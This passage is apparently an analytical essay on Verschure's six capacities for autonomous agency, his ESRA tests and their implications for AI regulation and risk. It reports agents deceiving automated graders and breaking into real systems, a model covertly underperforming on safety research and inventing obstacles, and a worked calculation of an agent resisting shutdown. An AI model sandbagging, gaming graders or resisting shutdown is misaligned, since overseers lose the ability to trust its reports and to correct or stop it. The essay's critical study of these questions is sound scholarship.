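The cascade also yields measures of Leeway and Diachronic Integrity. Leeway is *B*₀ × *Λ*, where *B*₀ is how evenly the first set of memories is spread over the available alternatives and *Λ* is how far expansion can search from there. Leeway is zero if there is only one option. It also falls if the search becomes chaotic, so more variety does not always mean more freedom. Integrity is the product of how many steps the deliberation takes, how far it narrows the options and how coherent it remains.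 It is low both for a quick impulse, which takes few steps, and for endless rumination, which never narrows the options.

### The ESRA tests

The Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA) is Verschure's alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if its conversation convinces a person that it is human. In ESRA, the tester assumes that a system has no autonomy and looks for evidence against that assumption. The tester changes something inside the system and looks for the predicted internal change before any change in behaviour. To test for drive, for example, the tester removes a need and checks whether the corresponding motivation disappears, then restores the need and checks whether the motivation returns. The system fails if the motivation follows reward instead.

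| Capacity | What ESRA measures | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Active Decoupling | Trust in the agent's own model, and whether it determines which layers act | Trust that never falls, or never recovers |
| Endogenous Drive | Whether motivation follows the agent's own needs | Motivation that follows reward or outlasts the need |
| Leeway | Breadth of options and reach of the search | A single option, or a search without any basis in the agent's history |
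| Normative Self-Governance | Social weight *β* and the three checks before action | Almost no social weight, as in a psychopath, or nothing else, as in a sycophant |
| Diachronic Integrity | Depth, narrowing and coherence of deliberation | Goals that dissolve before the agent acts, or rumination |
| Experiential Ownership | Match between projection and outcome, and how far the agent reduces its own needs | Disowning one's own acts, or owning acts that someone else controls |

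A system must pass on each of the six capacities, however well it scores on the others. Testers need access to the system's internal workings, which companies rarely grant. Without it, they can only vary the situation and observe how the system behaves. If this doesn't settle a question, the verdict is "not identified".

Nobody has yet run the full suite on any system. For the mid-2026 incidents, Verschure used the version that doesn't require internal access. He found the agents deficient in drive, norms and ownership and could not determine the other three capacities. In the first paper's audit, he finds current AI deficient in all six, but he describes the audit as a diagnosis, not a test. He also predicts that a system with externally supplied rules will fail on drive, leeway and ownership, and says that DACva is wrong if such a system fails on all six or on none. Drive and ownership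 are the only capacities found or predicted to be deficient in all three assessments. The audit therefore can't substitute for ESRA results, and the question of norms in particular remains open.

### Whether all six are necessary

Verschure hypothesizes that an autonomous agent needs all six capacities. He proposes to test this by disabling one capacity at a time in an artificial agent and checking for a specific failure. Removing the social weight should abolish self-governance but leave ownership intact, as he thinks happens in psychopathy. Disrupting the control error should do the reverse, as in anarchic hand syndrome, in which a person's hand makes purposeful movements that they don't intend. These disorders suggest that a person can lose either capacity and keep the other. They don't show that a responsible agent needs both, and courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their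 crimes.

One of his examples raises the same difficulty. The second paper opens and closes with Noor Inayat Khan, a British wireless operator who refused evacuation from occupied Paris and was shot at Dachau. Verschure suggests that her executioner had absorbed the regime's norms until his social weight exceeded its proper limit, while his drive and ownership remained intact. Under ESRA's rules the man fails on self-governance, yet Verschure insists that following orders did not relieve him of responsibility. Verschure could answer that responsibility depends on a capacity the man had and misused, but then measuring how an agent currently works doesn't settle whether it is responsible.

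The capacities are also less independent than they appear. Integrity requires leeway by definition, because an agent with only one option has nothing to narrow down. Verschure says self-trained game players lack four of the capacities, all because their reward comes from outside. If the lack of drive alone can produce four failures, his assessment is closer to one large objection to current AI than to six separate ones.

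One reply to that objection is that a functional equivalent might do without a body. Verschure accepts much of this, since he says that the capacities do not depend on any particular architecture, and his view of embodiment already leaves room for software. But he would not accept a system as an autonomous agent if it weighed reasons and followed norms but had no needs. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, argue that the usual requirements of control and knowledge pose no barrier in principle to responsible AI. Verschure's requirement of drive goes beyond these, and it depends on his view that norms do not matter to a system with nothing at stake. A person could agree that current AI lacks genuine agency for a narrower reason, such as that it pursues aims set by others, without accepting the other five capacities.

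A different worry about Experiential Ownership is that nobody can observe it from outside. Verschure responds by measuring how the agent compares projection and outcome, and he returns "not identified" when testers can't read that comparison. This makes his version of ownership testable in principle, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks responsibility requires felt experience, since a system could pass without feeling anything. He replies that a criterion nobody can measure is useless to people who must decide which systems to hold to account. That is a good reason for regulators to use his measure, but it doesn't show that experience is irrelevant to responsibility.

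The list can also be criticized for describing human agency and then finding that machines differ from humans, because Verschure took the capacities mainly from European philosophy, with support from neuroscience and anthropology. He replies that the capacities solve problems any agent faces in a social, H5W world, and that other animals have them in part. He also invites rivals to find a seventh capacity, which would have to prevent some failure that the six do not. However, he would look for that failure in the same philosophical record, which contains little about agents that can copy themselves or run in thousands of places at once. The human record cannot settle whether such an agent would need a single self that persists over time, as Diachronic Integrity assumes.

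## What his view implies for AI risk and regulation

Verschure intends the six capacities for lawmakers as well as scientists. The law holds people responsible because it assumes they are agents who choose what they do, while much of neuroscience and philosophy treats that choice as an illusion. Verschure calls this mismatch the agency schism and argues that AI has made it a practical problem. He writes that lawmakers now aspire to regulate "a phantom in machines and an illusion in humans", while AI-enhanced drones and software agents are starting to operate without direct human oversight. In the RUVID announcement, he adds that neither side knows how to define an agent.

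The European Union's AI Act illustrates the problem. It defines autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A drone that nobody is steering has some autonomy by that definition but may have none by Verschure's, because it does not act on needs of its own. He also objects to a 2025 declaration by UN and regional rapporteurs that AI cannot claim human rights. He regards the declaration as an empirical claim about capacities, which tests could one day refute, though he does not say that present systems deserve rights.

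### Who answers for what an AI system does

Verschure concludes that no current system approaches Responsible Autonomy and that any havoc such systems cause is "human-owned". The argument from there to a ranking of dangers is partly his and partly a reconstruction:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Present AI systems have no needs, and people supply their objectives and norms. | Verschure's |
| Such systems are therefore extensions of human agency. | Verschure's |
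| When they cause harm, the fault lies in how people designed or deployed them. | Verschure's |
| The main dangers are misuse, careless delegation and false attribution of agency. | He discusses all three, but the grouping is a reconstruction |
| These dangers are nearer than an AI system turning against humanity. | Reconstruction, based on his dismissal of warnings about extinction |

Verschure's discussion of misuse is mostly about war. He points to AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and to a former Ukrainian defence minister's aim of replacing infantry with robots. Every strike that kills civilians now raises the question of whether a person or a machine made the error, and his answer so far is always a person. In the companion paper, he worries that accountability is lost when people delegate decisions along a chain of humans and machines. He expects cruelty to be carried out through machines,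 not to originate in them.

His examples of careless delegation are the mid-2026 incidents in which AI agents exploited real computer systems. He blames people for specifying the tasks badly and for failing to contain and monitor the agents. He notes that harmful behaviour fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran its model with the ordinary safeguards of a real deployment.

Verschure calls it the Gorgian fallacy when people wrongly credit a system with agency because it writes persuasively. The name comes from the Greek orator Gorgias, who argued that speech can overpower its hearers. Often the fallacy is an innocent mistake, which he traces to the human bias towards seeing intentions behind events. But a company can also exploit it by claiming that its own engineering failure shows a machine developing a will. The company can then blame the machine and present the failure as "an existential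 threat that only its vendor can be trusted to pace".

Verschure gives no probability or timeline for human extinction. He describes the warnings as an industry narrative and cites the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in 2023. He thinks the hundredfold drop deflates this narrative, as does a finding that more capable models were no more prone to cheat than weaker ones. Both findings are relevant to how companies should deploy current models. But the hundredfold drop shows only that safeguards worked on one model, and a much more capable model might not respond the same way. A warning can be true even if it serves a company's interests, and the statement's signatories also included academic researchers with no AI product to sell.

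Verschure's claim that humans are responsible for the harm AI causes also leaves open which humans are responsible. Suppose one company trains a model, another deploys it, and a customer gives it a vague instruction that leads it to damage a stranger's computer. Verschure's argument implies that the model is not responsible, but it does not establish how to divide the blame among the two companies and the customer. He acknowledges that his theory does not cover legal liability.

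### What he proposes for regulators

In 2026 a group of heads of state and government called for an institution that would act "when capability thresholds are crossed". Verschure objects that they named no measurable quantity, and he proposes passing ESRA as the threshold. A system that fails counts as an artefact and its designer is responsible for it, while a system that passes falls under the stricter rules for frontier AI. He adds a separate set of safety tests, ESRA-S, for the constraints a deployer must impose on an artefact. People must be able to stop the system, some of its norms must be inviolable, and its internal model must be open to inspection and audit.

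This threshold has a serious weakness if the purpose is to prevent harm. ESRA measures agency, and a model could be capable of breaking into thousands of computers without having any needs of its own. Such a model would stay below the threshold however dangerous it became, so the stricter rules would never apply to it, though ESRA-S's inviolable norms might address some of the danger.

Verschure also wants regulators to be audited themselves. He describes a "regulators' paradox", in which an institution avoids collecting information that would oblige it to act. The institution has no needs, so it doesn't feel the consequences of failure, which fall on the public. Its staff do have needs, and they avoid a conflict by not collecting the information. He pairs this with an "ethicists' paradox", in which people who know a norm tend not to act on it when they would lose something by doing so. He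 cites studies of professional ethicists for this second paradox. His account of institutions extends DACva and still needs its own testing.

Verschure's view leads to a useful standard for human oversight. He thinks people and an AI system together may count as responsible if the people supply the capacities the system lacks. But the people must actually exercise those capacities, which a supervisor who approves every proposal without reading it does not do.

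### Whether a dangerous system has to be an agent

The main objection to taking comfort from Verschure's diagnosis is that a system can be dangerous without being an agent in his sense. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025; revised 2026) makes a similar argument about consciousness. It defines existential risk as the threat from a system with both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity, and this definition does not include consciousness. VanRullen argues that if a present-day AI system could be made conscious without becoming more intelligent, its abilities would still be limited and it would pose no greater threat to humanity.

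VanRullen also quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose an analysis of a program shows that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious gives no reason to change that prediction. The argument does not directly address Verschure's position, because he sets aside what experience feels like and asks whether a system has needs. But it applies equally well to needs. The prediction would also stand if the program had no needs of its own and an engineer had set its objective.

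The engineer need not have intended any harm. A system instructed to keep a service running might adopt the intermediate goal of avoiding a technician who wants to switch it off, because that helps it achieve its assigned goal. Verschure grants that some artificial agents pursue distant subgoals in the service of an external reward, so his theory allows for this danger even though he denies that the system has a purpose of its own.

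Verschure does not claim that models without needs will stop improving, but one could defend him by arguing that agency affects capability. A system without lasting commitments might be unable to carry out a long plan against human resistance, and a system without needs might remain poor at reading people. VanRullen similarly considers whether some advanced abilities require whatever produces consciousness. However, Verschure's inference that the agents in the mid-2026 incidents had nothing to lose suggests that lacking needs can also be dangerous, since such an agent would lose nothing even by acting destructively.

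In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, the biologists Noble and Noble (2025) take nearly the opposite position to VanRullen. They hold that the threat to humanity comes from agency, not intelligence, and that AI as currently conceived poses no threat of responsible agency. They argue that people have stored intelligence in books for thousands of years, and that readers know to blame the author when a book is wrong.

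The Nobles think organisms make choices by using random processes to generate new possibilities and comparing the results with the problem they face. The immune system works in a similar way. When it encounters an unfamiliar pathogen, it sharply increases the mutation rate in one region of its antibody genes and keeps whatever fits well enough. On the Nobles' account, adding random numbers to an algorithm would not be enough for agency, because people would have put the randomness there.

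Verschure reaches the same conclusion about present AI as the Nobles, though he rejects randomness as a source of freedom. This agreement gives the conclusion some support from outside his theory, but it would not help a regulator decide when the conclusion no longer applied, because a deterministic machine built to his design could pass ESRA and still fail the Nobles' test. The Nobles' comparison with books is also a weak argument about danger, because a book does nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas an AI agent can send messages, run programs and change files by itself.

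### The mid-2026 incidents as a test case

Verschure notes that in the mid-2026 incidents, the agents aimed their deception at automated graders, not at human overseers. That fits his view that they were pursuing an objective people had supplied, since deceiving a grader is a way to score well on an assigned task. Nothing in his account of the incidents suggests that the agents had goals of their own, which in his view would have to come from their own needs.

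But the agents got into real computer systems even though they had no needs. VanRullen's criteria of capability and objective explain that danger better, although the incidents fell far short of threatening humanity. The Nobles' comparison with a book does not account for it.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is harder to reconcile with Verschure's view. The model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI framed coding tasks as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it framed matched tasks as research on making models more capable. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without disclosing that it was doing worse work. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks and found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but could not identify the exact cause.

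### The risk of succeeding

Verschure considers artificial agency possible and has begun building towards it with ADA-Collab. The Nobles also think it may be possible, but they call it a real threat to humanity and want regulation in place before researchers succeed. Verschure concedes that an agent that passes ESRA "may resist shutdown".

The reason is the social weight, *β*. If *β* is 0.4, physical needs have a weight of 0.6. Say the threat of shutdown counts 0.9 against complying, and the social value of obeying counts 0.8 in favour. The case against is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the case in favour is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the agent is inclined to resist. A *β* above about 0.53 would reverse the result, but *β* changes with experience, so a deployer could not rely on it staying that high. Learned norms enter the same calculation, so a strong enough need can outweigh any of them.

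Verschure's remedy is for the deployer to build in a stop mechanism and a class of norms that the agent could neither unlearn nor trade against its needs. ESRA-S would test for both. He keeps these tests separate from the evidence for autonomy because, as he points out, an animal that can't be stopped is still autonomous.

This is a sensible precaution, but it is hard to reconcile with his criticism of guardrails. He argues that a system cannot apply guardrails in social situations without interpreting them, and the same must be true of a built-in norm. A rule against harming people may be impossible to unlearn, but the agent would still have to judge what counts as harm, using its learned model of the world. An agent that can model other people and plan ahead might also learn to keep them from wanting to use the stop.

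Giving an agent needs might also make it safer, since a DACva agent can consider a person's distress when making decisions. VanRullen discusses a related hope, that conscious AI would feel empathy and avoid hurting people, but notes that humans have created existential threats despite being conscious. He also warns that a conscious system might become dangerous because people mistreated it. Verschure, by contrast, expects people to be the ones who suffer and calls concern about machine suffering a distraction. This view is hard to reconcile with his plan to build agents that have something at stake.

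Verschure's theory does not transfer responsibility to machines today, but he predicts that such a transfer may become possible and says humanity should prepare for it. If that happened, a deployer who had fixed an agent's stop and its deepest norms would share responsibility with the agent for what it did. He has not yet worked out how to divide that responsibility.
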